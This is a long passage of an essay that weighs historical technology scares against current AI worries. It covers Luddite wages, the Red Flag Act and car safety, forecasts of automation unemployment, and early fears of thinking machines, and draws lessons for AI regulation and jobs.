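All of these are averages, and the losses were concentrated in particular trades. The best figures are for cotton handloom weavers, who were a much larger group than the knitters and croppers. A weaver earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830, according to the series Acemoglu and Johnson use. Prices changed far less, so real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings could buy, and the average of the four fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. The weavers were petitioning for help and had a reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

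The power loom can't account for all of this. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and weavers' pay had already been falling for years. Anyone could learn the trade, and it had attracted too many people. In his study of the weavers, Allen dates the collapse later than Acemoglu and Johnson do, to the years after the war ended in 1815 and above all to the 1820s, when power looms were spreading quickly. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

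Weavers had few alternatives to staying in the trade, although the historian David Landes thought that many stayed because they were stubbornly attached to their independence. Until the 1820s the cotton factories were not hiring fast enough to take large numbers of them, and no other industry was booming. The spinners of the 1780s had moved into weaving, but this time no neighbouring trade needed so many workers.

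A sceptic who counted cotton jobs in 1820 would have been right that machinery was creating them, but employment figures would not have shown most of the harm to workers. Between 1806 and 1820, the number of people working in cotton rose from 274,000 to 336,000, while their average weekly pay fell by nearly half.

### The insult and the forecast

The tech investor David Friedberg, a White House adviser, made the usual comparison to the Luddites on a podcast in 2026, calling the idea that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day." The novelist Stephen King made a similar comparison in *The Atlantic* after learning that developers had trained an AI model on his books. He wrote that he would not forbid it, any more than he would be a Luddite "hammering a steam loom to pieces".

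Allen's figures, like Clark's, make a strong case for using the word this way. Real wages more than doubled in the sixty years after 1840. If the Luddites had won, and every other threatened trade had copied them, their great-grandchildren would probably have been much poorer, so it is reasonable to say that stopping the machines would have been a mistake. But this doesn't show that the Luddites were wrong about the machines. They made no forecast about 1900. They said that the machines, as their employers were using them, would take away their living, and something like that happened to many textile workers.

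The Transformer essay *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* bases its forecast on the Luddites' defeat, though it readily accepts that life was grim for the workers. It argues that the Luddites failed because they were few. Britain employed as many as a million people in textiles, but active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands. They were mostly skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships and believed that the trade owed them a living. Hardship was nothing new for unskilled workers, and most people stood to gain from cheaper cloth. The essayist expects most people to gain from AI too, because the same change that leaves fewer openings for junior lawyers also lowers legal bills for everyone else.

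The essayist offers Parliament's large majorities as evidence that the Luddites had little support. But more than nine in ten men could not vote for that Parliament, and Merchant says crowds cheered the Luddites in the streets. This matters for the forecast because the people whom AI threatens can vote. The essayist concedes most of this, noting that lawyers, doctors and writers make up more of the population than skilled textile workers did and have far more influence on politics and the press. The essayist also concedes that the gap between losing the old work and finding new work may be longer this time, or may never close.

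One reader took up that last possibility in a reply below the Transformer essay. The reader argues that earlier machines changed how people produced things but left their abilities as valuable as before, while AI replaces analysis and writing, which are the basis of skilled work today. The reader adds that the industries that once took in displaced workers are now open to automation too, so Engels' pause might become permanent.

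The claim that earlier machines left workers' skills useful is too generous. Allen concludes that the power loom devalued weavers' old skills, and croppers had no use for their shears in a mill. The claim that displaced workers need other jobs to move to, and that AI might take those too, is much stronger because it fits what happened in cotton. Displaced spinners did well when they could move to handloom weaving, while displaced weavers did badly when they had nothing comparable to move to. If AI learns the neighbouring jobs at the same time as the original one, the weavers are the better precedent, but we can't tell from the history of cotton whether it will.

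Another commenter on the Transformer essay describes an "Ad Normalis fallacy", arguing that we accept the loom because we were born after it and find it normal, and that humanity never decided it was a good idea. That may explain why the Luddites now look silly. But people also have a better reason than habit to accept the loom, which is the wage figures for the later nineteenth century.

### The Luddites as a model

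In recent years some AI critics have started calling themselves Luddites. One of them, Merchant, told NPR that the real Luddites were against "technology being used to exploit people". Students have founded Luddite clubs and given up their smartphones, and activists in New York held the Summer of Ludd, a series of events without social media. Northeastern Global News noted that *The Wall Street Journal* had declared 2026 "Hot Luddite Summer". In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a podcast with the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman and Merchant (2026) discussed the hundreds of workers whom Merchant has interviewed about AI. Merchant sees their stories as part of an old struggle in which bosses use new technology as leverage.

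*We should all be Luddites* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, asks lawmakers to regulate how employers and governments use AI as well as how companies develop it. It calls for clear rules on how employers may monitor workers and on where AI may replace human decision-makers. It also urges journalists to stop repeating the industry's claim that these developments are inevitable.

Merchant answers the objection that the Luddites lost by arguing that they had no lawful way to bargain, while the Hollywood writers and actors who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, had unions that could force their employers to negotiate. Acemoglu and Johnson's history partly supports him. They argue that workers share in the gains from machinery when it creates new tasks for people and when workers have enough power to claim part of the profit. British workers in 1811 had neither advantage. Bargaining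 power alone would not have saved handloom weaving, though it might have won the weavers better terms while the trade declined.

The revival also makes the original Luddites seem a little more agreeable than they were. The distinction between a machine and its misuse fits the Nottingham knitters, who wanted fair rates for work on frames, but it fits the croppers less well, because the shearing frame took away their work however the owner used it. Anyone who takes the movement as a model has to account for its violence, since Luddites beat George Ball in his own home.

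### From Leo XIII to Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV has drawn on the same history without recommending the Luddites. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching, concerns the protection of the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's notice of the *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That was 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The date was almost certainly deliberate. According to Jesuits Africa, Leo XIV told the cardinals two days after his election that he took his name mainly because Leo XIII had addressed the social question during "the first great industrial revolution".

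Leo XIII accepted the factory and defended private property, but he also said that employers owed workers enough to live on and that workers had a right to form associations. A critic of AI can therefore cite him without wanting to stop the technology or settling whether Allen or Crafts is right about wages. A sceptic can point out that British real wages had already been rising for half a century by the time of his 1891 encyclical, so it can't have caused the recovery, and that it came far too late to help the handloom weavers.

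### The long run and a working life

A weaver who was 20 when the Luddites broke their first frames was 39 in 1830, when his trade paid less than a third of what it had in 1806. He would have been 59 in 1850, around when Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity began to spread more widely. They quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, who say that by many estimates wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to reflect the new productivity. On Clark's figures, the average labourer's wages caught up much sooner, though the weaver's did not.

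So the Luddites could be right about their own lives even if they were wrong about the long run. A sceptic who cites them to reassure a 50-year-old translator may be making a sound prediction about her grandchildren, but she was probably asking about her own future.

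## The automobile

Unlike the Luddites, who feared for their wages, people who objected to cars were more often afraid of being run over. Both Andreessen and Pessimists Archive list the car among the things that people feared needlessly. The usual evidence is Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, better known as the Red Flag Act. In the popular story, timid politicians made every motorist drive slowly behind a man with a red flag, and so lost the car industry to France, Germany and the United States.

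The law did hamper early motorists, but Parliament passed it to regulate heavy steam engines, about twenty years before anyone built a practical petrol car. Many of its supporters wanted more steam engines on the roads.

### The Red Flag Act

The Act set a speed limit of 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Every vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help horses past. Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reprints some less famous rules. For example, the driver could never sound the whistle and had to stop at once if anyone with a horse put up a hand.

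The usual vehicle on the road was the traction engine, a steam engine that travelled from farm to farm, hauling heavy loads or powering farm machinery. The Act allowed engines up to 9 feet wide and 14 tons in weight. One MP pointed out that some country lanes were only 12 feet wide (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 26 April 1865).

The 1865 Act lowered the speed limits set by the *Locomotive Act 1861*, which had allowed 10 miles an hour on the open road and 5 in towns. But the 1861 Act had been restrictive in another way, because it let the Home Secretary issue orders limiting the hours when engines could travel if local people complained of danger. John Agnew, who went through the newspapers and parliamentary papers of the 1860s, found that these orders increasingly hampered farm work. Where one was in force, a ploughing engine could not use the road in daytime even to get from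 one field to the next.

Hansard's *Second Reading* records the Earl of Hardwicke introducing the 1865 bill to the House of Lords. He said the Home Secretary's orders had almost put a stop to "a valuable mode of traction", and that the bill would remove the power to make them. In exchange, engines would have to go more slowly and have a man in front. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, said he would have to give up the machines if he could move them only between midnight and six in the morning.

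The bill's opponents in the Lords thought it too lenient. The Earl of Carnarvon complained that it removed some of the most valuable safeguards in the old law. The Earl of Caithness was an enthusiast and wanted fewer restrictions. He had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without frightening any horses, though he admitted to frightening many people. Even so, he thought it was a good idea to have a man walk in front of the engine.

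MPs disagreed about how dangerous the engines were. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons there had been fatal accidents. Another member said engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without one. A third, Colonel Sykes, thought there "appeared to be a panic" about public safety. So the argument from past panics has a small precedent in the Red Flag debate itself. Sykes may have been right about the degree of alarm, even though engines had killed people.

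The flag seems to have been a late addition, since the bill that Carnarvon criticised had the man signalling with his hand.

### What happened to the flag

Popular accounts disagree about when the flag requirement ended. Mental Floss and Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses* say that it lasted until 1896. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) says that Parliament abolished it in 1878, and the statutes show that Motor Sport is right, at least for England. Section 29 of the *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* replaced the paragraph that required the flag. The new paragraph still required somebody to walk in front, but it reduced the distance to 20 yards and did not mention a flag.

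By then the flag had little support. According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in 1877 that it frightened horses "to a considerable extent", citing evidence given to a parliamentary committee. A year later, Hansard reports, the minister in charge of the new bill said that everyone agreed on dropping the flag, which "did more harm than good".

Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, eight years after Parliament dropped the national red flag requirement in England. No national law in England ever required a petrol car to follow a red flag.

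People were already making this mistake at the time. Some counties kept the flag in their own byelaws, although the 1878 Act gave them no power to do so. In May 1895 the MP Dadabhai Naoroji complained in the Commons that electric and petrol vehicles ran freely in Paris, while British ones needed an attendant with a red flag. According to Hansard, the minister who replied did not correct him. A photograph also shows Charles Rolls, later of Rolls-Royce, driving his first car behind a man with a flag.

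The police seem to have known the law better. In January 1896 a village constable in Kent saw a Mr Arnold drive past in an imported Benz at about 8 miles an hour, chased him and caught him half an hour later. According to Motor Sport, the constable objected that the car should have had three people in charge, one of them walking in front, but he did not mention a flag. Arnold paid more than £4 in fines and costs.

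Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* freed motorists from the old restrictions by exempting a new class of vehicle, the "light locomotive". It had to weigh less than three tons, give off no visible smoke or vapour in normal use, and pull no more than one other vehicle. Heavy engines remained under the old rules, and in 1908 an MP was still complaining that their owners habitually ignored the requirement for a person to walk 20 yards ahead (Hansard, 1908).

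| Law | Speed limit in country and town | Minimum crew | Person walking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph and 5 mph | Two | None |
| 1865 | 4 mph and 2 mph | Three | At least 60 yards, with a red flag |
| 1878, in England | 4 mph and 2 mph | Three | At least 20 yards, no flag |
| 1896, for light vehicles | 14 mph, or less where regulations said so | None | None |

A sceptic can fairly reply that the flag mattered little. For ten years after Benz's patent, the law limited cars to walking pace, which removed most of the reason to use one, with or without a flag.

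### Who wanted the law, and what it cost

Many accounts blame the car's competitors for the 1865 Act. Marsden (2015), in the newspaper column *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, says that it followed intense lobbying by the railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages. Kyprianou, a law student at the Open University, adds that these industries were afraid of the automobile, but they can hardly have feared it in 1865, before there was an automobile industry. *The growth of motor traffic*, a chapter of the British government's 1963 report *Traffic in Towns*, more plausibly attributes the Act to Parliament's wish to protect the railways from steam coaches.

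Steam coaches once competed for passengers. Agnew mentions one that carried nearly 3,000 people around London in about a month in 1836. But by 1860 they had almost disappeared, and most engines on the roads were used for farming. The lobbying clearly recorded in 1865 came from farmers and engine owners who wanted relief from the daytime bans. Railway companies may have worked against them in private, but Marsden's column is weak evidence of this, and Kyprianou cites the same column.

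The case for blaming vested interests is stronger for the years before 1861, when some toll-road trusts charged steam vehicles more than horse-drawn ones. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, says the 1861 Act ended these higher tolls and that the number of steam vehicles on the roads then grew faster. Promoters of steam had helped get the Act passed.

Estimates of the damage also vary. Marsden quotes a writer who thought the Red Flag Act stopped innovation in powered road transport for over a quarter of a century, while *Traffic in Towns* says only that the law held back the car for a few years. For petrol cars the delay can't have been much more than ten years, because none existed before 1886.

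The law probably did delay the car in Britain somewhat. In June 1895, according to Hansard, the minister George Shaw-Lefevre told the Commons about the petrol, steam and electric carriages he had heard of in Paris, and about one that had averaged 15 miles an hour on the run to Bordeaux. British investors set up the Daimler Motor Company only in January 1896, when reform was on its way. Some historians of the industry think the law stifled the new business, while others put more weight on cheap coal, good steam engines, and engineers who cared more about fine workmanship than about making cars in quantity. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles, so the damage did not last.

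The law's effect on steam vehicles is harder to judge. Without it, somebody might have developed a light steam carriage in the 1870s, but steam coaches had already failed once when there was no such law.

Parliament defined the vehicles too broadly. The Act covered any vehicle "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", so its rules for a 14-ton engine also applied to the small cars that came later.

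### Farmers and pedestrians in America

Vermont passed its own version of the red flag law in 1894 and dropped it two years later. Most early American hostility to cars was less official. Cars belonged to rich people from the towns, who drove through farming country for pleasure, frightened horses, killed chickens and raised clouds of dust. Some farmers dug ditches or stretched ropes across the roads. In 1906 Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, warned that nothing did more to spread socialist feeling than the sight of motorists.

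This episode fits the sceptics' story quite well. Henry Ford brought out the cheap Model T in 1908, and by 1920 nearly a third of American farms had a car. Familiarity must have helped farmers accept cars, but so did the price. A farmer who objected to cars in 1905 was putting up with somebody else's hobby, but by 1920 he could benefit from owning one himself.

Opposition in the cities grew as cars became more common. Motor vehicles killed about 1,600 Americans in 1910, 12,000 in 1920 and 31,000 in 1930. Many of the dead in the cities were pedestrians, and many of those were children. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) how cities held parades for the dead and put up monuments to children killed by cars, and how newspapers printed cartoons of the motorist as the Grim Reaper.

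Norton argues that this was a dispute about who owned the street. By long custom, a city street was a public place where people could walk wherever they liked and children could play. On that view, a fast car was an intruder, and its driver was to blame for whatever it hit. In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car in the city to have a device that limited its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

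After that scare, the motor industry worked to change people's idea of the street. It helped popularise the word "jaywalker", from "jay", a country bumpkin who did not know how to behave in town. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that largely confined pedestrians to crossings, and a conference organised by Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, used it as a basis for a model code for other cities. By about 1930 most people accepted that streets were mainly for cars.

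Grady and Castro say that society often adapted in ways that prevented the harms people feared from earlier technologies. The automobile did cause the feared harm, and much of the adapting fell to the people being killed. The anger of the 1920s may now look quaint partly because the car's defenders won and we grew up with their rules.

### Failure and harm

The best-known mistake about cars was to underestimate them. In 1903 a Detroit banker supposedly advised Horace Rackham, Henry Ford's lawyer, not to invest in the Ford Motor Company, because the horse was here to stay and the automobile was "only a novelty—a fad". Rackham invested $5,000 anyway and sold his shares in 1919 for $12.5 million.

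The usual source is Sarah Bushnell's *The Truth About Henry Ford*, an admiring biography published in 1922, nineteen years after the conversation, when the car's success was already clear. The banker may well have said something of the sort, but the wording is doubtful. In Bushnell's version, he points out of the window at the cyclists, says there are fewer of them than a year ago, and predicts that people will tire of cars in the same way. He was reasoning from a reference class of past crazes, which led him to the wrong prediction.

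Lists of bad predictions often put this banker alongside the people who were afraid of cars, though they made nearly opposite claims. He thought cars would fail, in which case they would have injured few people. The Cincinnati petitioners were worried because they assumed cars would succeed. The car's success proved the banker wrong and made the petitioners' fear come true on a far larger scale. The same confusion is possible with AI. Someone who calls it a bubble and someone who thinks it may become dangerously powerful are both "negative about AI", but evidence that AI is improving quickly counts against the first view and, if anything, supports the second.

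The World Health Organization estimates that road traffic killed 1.19 million people in 2021, a figure that would have sounded hysterical if someone had predicted it in 1900.

Some of those deaths would have happened without cars, because horses kill people too. The transport researcher Eric Morris, in *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (2007), reports that horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900, a higher rate per resident than motor traffic caused there a century later. The comparison favours the car, but it uses a figure for cars that follows decades of work to make them safer.

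### How cars became safer

For the first half of the twentieth century, American safety campaigns concentrated on the driver. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash during the First World War and wondered why, instead studied how people survive impacts. In 1942 he published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet, and found that the body could withstand enormous forces if something spread them out and slowed the stop. In a car crash, most of the injuries come from a second collision, when the people inside hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windscreen. Car makers could therefore save lives even if drivers kept making mistakes.

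DeHaven and other researchers had worked much of this out by the 1950s, but manufacturers were slow to use it. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused carmakers of putting style and cost before safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, with no votes against it in either house. The government could now set safety standards for new cars, and it soon required seat belts and steering columns that collapse on impact.

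Nader's most famous target was the Chevrolet Corvair, which he said was prone to go out of control, but a 1972 government study found that it handled about as well as similar cars of its time. A critic can be right about a general danger even when wrong about a leading example.

Traffic death rates do not clearly support either side. Americans suffered about 24 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2011. The rate fell 77 per cent in the 45 years before the federal law took effect and 80 per cent in the 45 years after it. A sceptic could say that cars were already getting safer at almost the same pace before the law. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer took more risks.

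But the rate had stopped falling before Congress acted, rising from about 4.9 in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966. Rules such as driving tests, speed limits and traffic lights had also contributed to the earlier improvement, along with better roads and medicine. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the federal road safety agency, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 614,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The 1966 Act was not responsible for all of this, because manufacturers had fitted some of the equipment before they had to, and belts saved many more people once the states required people to wear them. Even so, it is hard to believe that drivers cancelled out a benefit of that size by driving less carefully, as Peltzman argued.

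### Calabresi's gift

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, used to give his students a puzzle, which he published in *Ideals, Beliefs, Attitudes, and the Law* (1985). An evil deity offers society a gift that will make life more pleasant in almost any way people like. In return, the deity wants to pick a thousand young people at random every year and kill them horribly. The students nearly always refuse. Calabresi then asks them how the gift differs from the automobile, which kills many times that number.

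There are some differences. Drivers choose to take on part of the risk, although a child on the pavement does not choose it. Cars also save lives, for instance by getting people to hospital. People bought cars one at a time, for good reasons of their own, and the deaths built up gradually, so society never had to accept or reject the whole bargain at once.

The most important difference is that the deity demands a fixed number of lives, whereas people could make driving safer. The American death rate per mile driven is now about a twentieth of what it was in 1921.

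Most people who know how many die on the roads would still not give up cars, and they may be right. But deciding that the benefits are worth the deaths is different from finding that the warnings were false.

### The red flag in the debate over AI

Opponents of AI regulation like to cite the Red Flag Act because it is short, vivid and easy to laugh at. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, says that the rule requiring a man with a flag was introduced when the motor car was the latest invention, and treats it as a classic case of excessive precaution. That is wrong about the timing, at least in Britain, where the rule came before the motor car. Another AEI post quotes the Act with its correct date, 1865, as an early example of safety rules for a technology with many uses.

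*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, published in the Washington University Law Review in July 2026, makes a more careful version of the argument. It uses the Act to discuss California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated the most advanced AI models but was vetoed by the governor in 2024. The article accepts that the Victorians had legitimate fears, but argues that they were wrong to write rigid rules without foreseeing how small and nimble road vehicles would become. It warns legislators not to make the same mistake with AI.

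The article repeats the claim that the flag lasted until 1896 and relies on Marsden's column for its account of the lobbying. Unusually, it acknowledges in a footnote that proving the supposed damaging delay to British industry is beyond its scope, and says its argument requires only that people have believed in the delay.

The article also uses history to argue against laws that are too weak. The American food and drug law of 1906 concentrated on labels and left gaps that lasted for decades. According to the article, the Californian bill had a similar weakness, because it would have covered only models that took a vast amount of computing and money to train. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used about 3 per cent of the bill's computing threshold, yet it outscored leading models from a few months earlier. A poor definition can make a law too narrow as easily as too broad, so the Red Flag Act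 supports careful drafting and frequent revision better than it supports having no law.

AI critics also reply that the car is a success partly because its critics won some of their fights. Even in Britain, freedom for motorists came with new duties. The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour, but also introduced number plates and driving licences and gave the courts power to disqualify bad drivers. Few motorists today would want to share the road with drivers who were not subject to these rules. The cars that sceptics say we live happily with have had their brakes inspected, and their drivers have passed a test.

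This reply doesn't show that any particular AI rule is good, and the 4-mile-an-hour limit shows that safety rules can be badly wrong. But the history of the car also shows that waiting to regulate can do harm. Britain wrote its rules two decades before the petrol car existed, and they probably delayed its progress by a few years. The United States didn't set national safety standards for car design until 1966, and by then about one and a half million Americans had died on the roads.

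## Automation and the fear of mass unemployment

People who predicted that machines would leave much of the population without work have a far worse record than people who feared cars, whose fears came true. People have repeated this prediction since the Luddites, including some of the best economists and engineers of their time, but no industrial country has yet run out of work because of its machines.

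Risk sceptics draw on past fears that automation would cause mass unemployment. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, writes in a blog post about Andreessen's essay that each time such fears arose, technology eventually created more jobs than it destroyed. He concedes that the concerns about AI "may well be in a class by themselves", but he expects a shift about as large as the earlier shifts out of farming and manufacturing.

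### Four forecasts

Ricardo made the first serious economic case for the fear of mass unemployment in 1821, in the new chapter on machinery in his *Principles of Political Economy*. He imagined a capitalist who has £7,000 invested in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, so he is no poorer, and he takes his £2,000 as usual. But he has only £5,500 left for next year's wages, so more than half of the workers lose their jobs.

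Ricardo showed only that machinery could put people out of work, and did not say that it would do so throughout the economy. He thought owners usually paid for machines out of new savings, in which case nobody need lose a job, and he warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad.

John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He meant unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes wrote the essay to reassure his readers. He thought the problem was temporary, and that within a hundred years people would be four to eight times as rich and might work 15 hours a week.

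In February 1961, with American unemployment close to 7 per cent, *Time* magazine published an article called "The Automation Jobless". Many experts were worried about layoffs but more concerned that "automation may prevent the economy from creating enough new jobs", because the new industries had few openings for the unskilled workers whom machines were replacing. A year later President Kennedy called full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge of the 1960s.

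In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which the signatories expected to need "progressively less human labor". They concluded that a job could no longer be the normal way to get an income, and asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income.

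| Forecast | By when | What employment did |
|---|---|---|
| Ricardo, 1821: machinery can make workers redundant | No date | The labour force of Great Britain grew from about 6 million in 1821 to nearly 17 million in 1901, roughly in step with the population |
| Keynes, 1930: a spell of technological unemployment, then a 15-hour week | 2030 | British unemployment passed 20% in the early 1930s, but was usually below 3% in the 1950s |
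| *Time*, 1961: too few new jobs | No date, but soon | US employment rose from 66 million in 1961 to 78 million in 1969 |
| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964: steadily less need for labour | No date, but already under way | US unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969 |

A collapse in spending was the main cause of mass unemployment in the early 1930s, the only period when forecasts of it seem to have come true. If machines had been to blame, the unemployment should have lasted, since the machines were still there. Keynes overestimated how much working hours would fall as people grew richer. Britons are now more than four times as rich as in 1930, yet most full-time workers still work well over 30 hours a week.

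A commission that Congress had set up to study automation responded to the American alarm in February 1966. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the head of IBM and Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union. They concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Machines influenced which people lost their jobs, but overall demand for goods and services had far more effect on how many people were unemployed, and for how long. Demand was very strong at the time because of a large tax cut in 1964 and spending on the Vietnam War.

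The commission still recommended a minimum income for families, close to what *The Triple Revolution* had asked for, and half a million public jobs for people who had not benefited from the boom. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who are neither working nor looking for work has risen from about 3 per cent in 1960 to about 11 per cent now. Economists disagree about how much of that rise is due to machines.

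### Why the work did not run out

Suppose that 100 people make 1,000 chairs a week, and a new machine lets 50 people make the same number.

1. Each chair now costs less to make. If chair makers compete with one another, the price falls.
2. Customers buy more chairs because they are cheaper. If they buy 2,000, all 100 workers keep their jobs. If they buy 1,400, only 70 do.
3. Customers who don't want more chairs have money left over. They spend it on other things, such as restaurant meals, and somebody has to cook those. If the price doesn't fall, the factory's owner has the extra money to spend or invest.
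4. New products, and the machines themselves, bring tasks that nobody did before. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of job that did not exist in 1940.

The economist James Bessen used bank tellers as an example of the second step. Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines helped to cut the number of tellers in a typical American city branch by more than a third. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened about 40 per cent more of them, and the total number of tellers rose slightly. Later, customers started to bank by phone and computer, and banks closed branches. The number of tellers fell sharply, and those who lost their jobs had to look for work elsewhere.

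The process can fail in several places. If frightened people hoard the money they save, as they did in 1931, the third step stops. Displaced workers also have to be able to get the new jobs. In *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the American economy to create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, but they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

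The condition that matters most for AI is that people remain better or cheaper than machines at enough of the work customers want. The condition held easily for every earlier machine. A power loom, for example, could weave but couldn't cook a meal or keep accounts.

Some economists doubt that even very capable AI would cause lasting mass unemployment. The labour-market analyst Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that it won't, although he expects declining wages and costly moves for many of the workers affected. He complains that people who predict both explosive growth and mass unemployment never explain what all the extra output is for. That is a good question, but the owners of the machines could buy the output themselves, or governments could tax the owners and give everyone else money to spend. Sales could then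 hold up without much demand for human labour, because machines would make most of what people bought.

### Workers and horses

In 1983 the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human workers would lose their importance to production as horses had after farmers got tractors, first gradually and then completely. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

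The comparison is more awkward for sceptics than it first appears, because machinery increased the demand for horses for most of the nineteenth century. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses hauled them to and from the station, so more trains meant more work for horses. The historian Gregory Clark says that the number of working horses in England peaked only in 1901, at about 3.25 million. Anyone judging by the record that year would have concluded that engines create jobs for horses. Clark adds that horses could always have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage wouldn't have covered their feed.

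The usual reply to the comparison between workers and horses is that horses had little to offer except muscle, while people can learn new tasks. When machines took over the lifting, people moved to work that needed judgement, speech or skilled hands. This fully answers the fear that machines like the tractor would cause mass unemployment, but how well it answers the same fear about AI depends on how much of that work AI learns to do.

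Economists also appeal to comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour of her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Similarly, people might keep the jobs in which AI's lead is smallest, even if AI is better at everything. But this argument depends on the surgeon's hours being scarce. If a company can run another copy of an AI system for less than it costs to feed a secretary, then in theory the secretary can still find work, but not at a wage he can live on, just as horses' work stopped covering the cost of their upkeep.

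Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of technology, gave a different reply in 2015 to the comparison between workers and horses. People own property and vote, which horses never did, and they often want to deal with other people, as when they pay to see a play. This taste for human company could preserve some jobs. Property and votes protect incomes better than they protect employment, but people with an income and no job would still be much better off than the horses were. Alan Blinder leaves the question open in *Will AI make the Luddites (mostly) right?*, which has no text beyond its title.

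### Fears of thinking machines

Some people feared that machines would take control as well as jobs. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, that people were becoming their servants by feeding and repairing them, and that humanity should destroy them all while it still could. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler was at least half joking, and he did not say when machines would take over.

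A sceptic can fairly point out that the fear of artificial minds in 1863 did not come from studying computers. Today's critics may also start from an old unease about such minds and find technical reasons afterwards. This would explain why the fear keeps returning, but the fear could still be correct, just as people rightly suspected that plague was contagious long before anyone had seen a bacterium.

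The press alarm of the 1940s is a better case for the sceptics. In February 1946 the US Army showed journalists ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and newspapers were soon writing about "electronic brains". ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second, but its operators might spend days moving cables and switches to set up a new problem. Later that year the British physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object to the phrase "electronic brain", because the machines could only follow instructions that somebody had already thought out. Newspaper readers who worried about becoming the machines' "degenerate serfs", a phrase Boran recalls, had believed the hype.

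Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. During the Second World War, he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically. Pessimists Archive calls him "The Original AI Doomer".

In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the union leader who later sat on the automation commission, that new control devices would lead to factories without employees. He said the resulting unemployment could only be disastrous, and he expected a crisis in ten to twenty years. A year later he wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". Twenty years after his letter, American unemployment was 3.5 per cent. Wiener understood the machines as well as anyone, but his forecast also depended on what employers and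 customers would do, which he badly misjudged.

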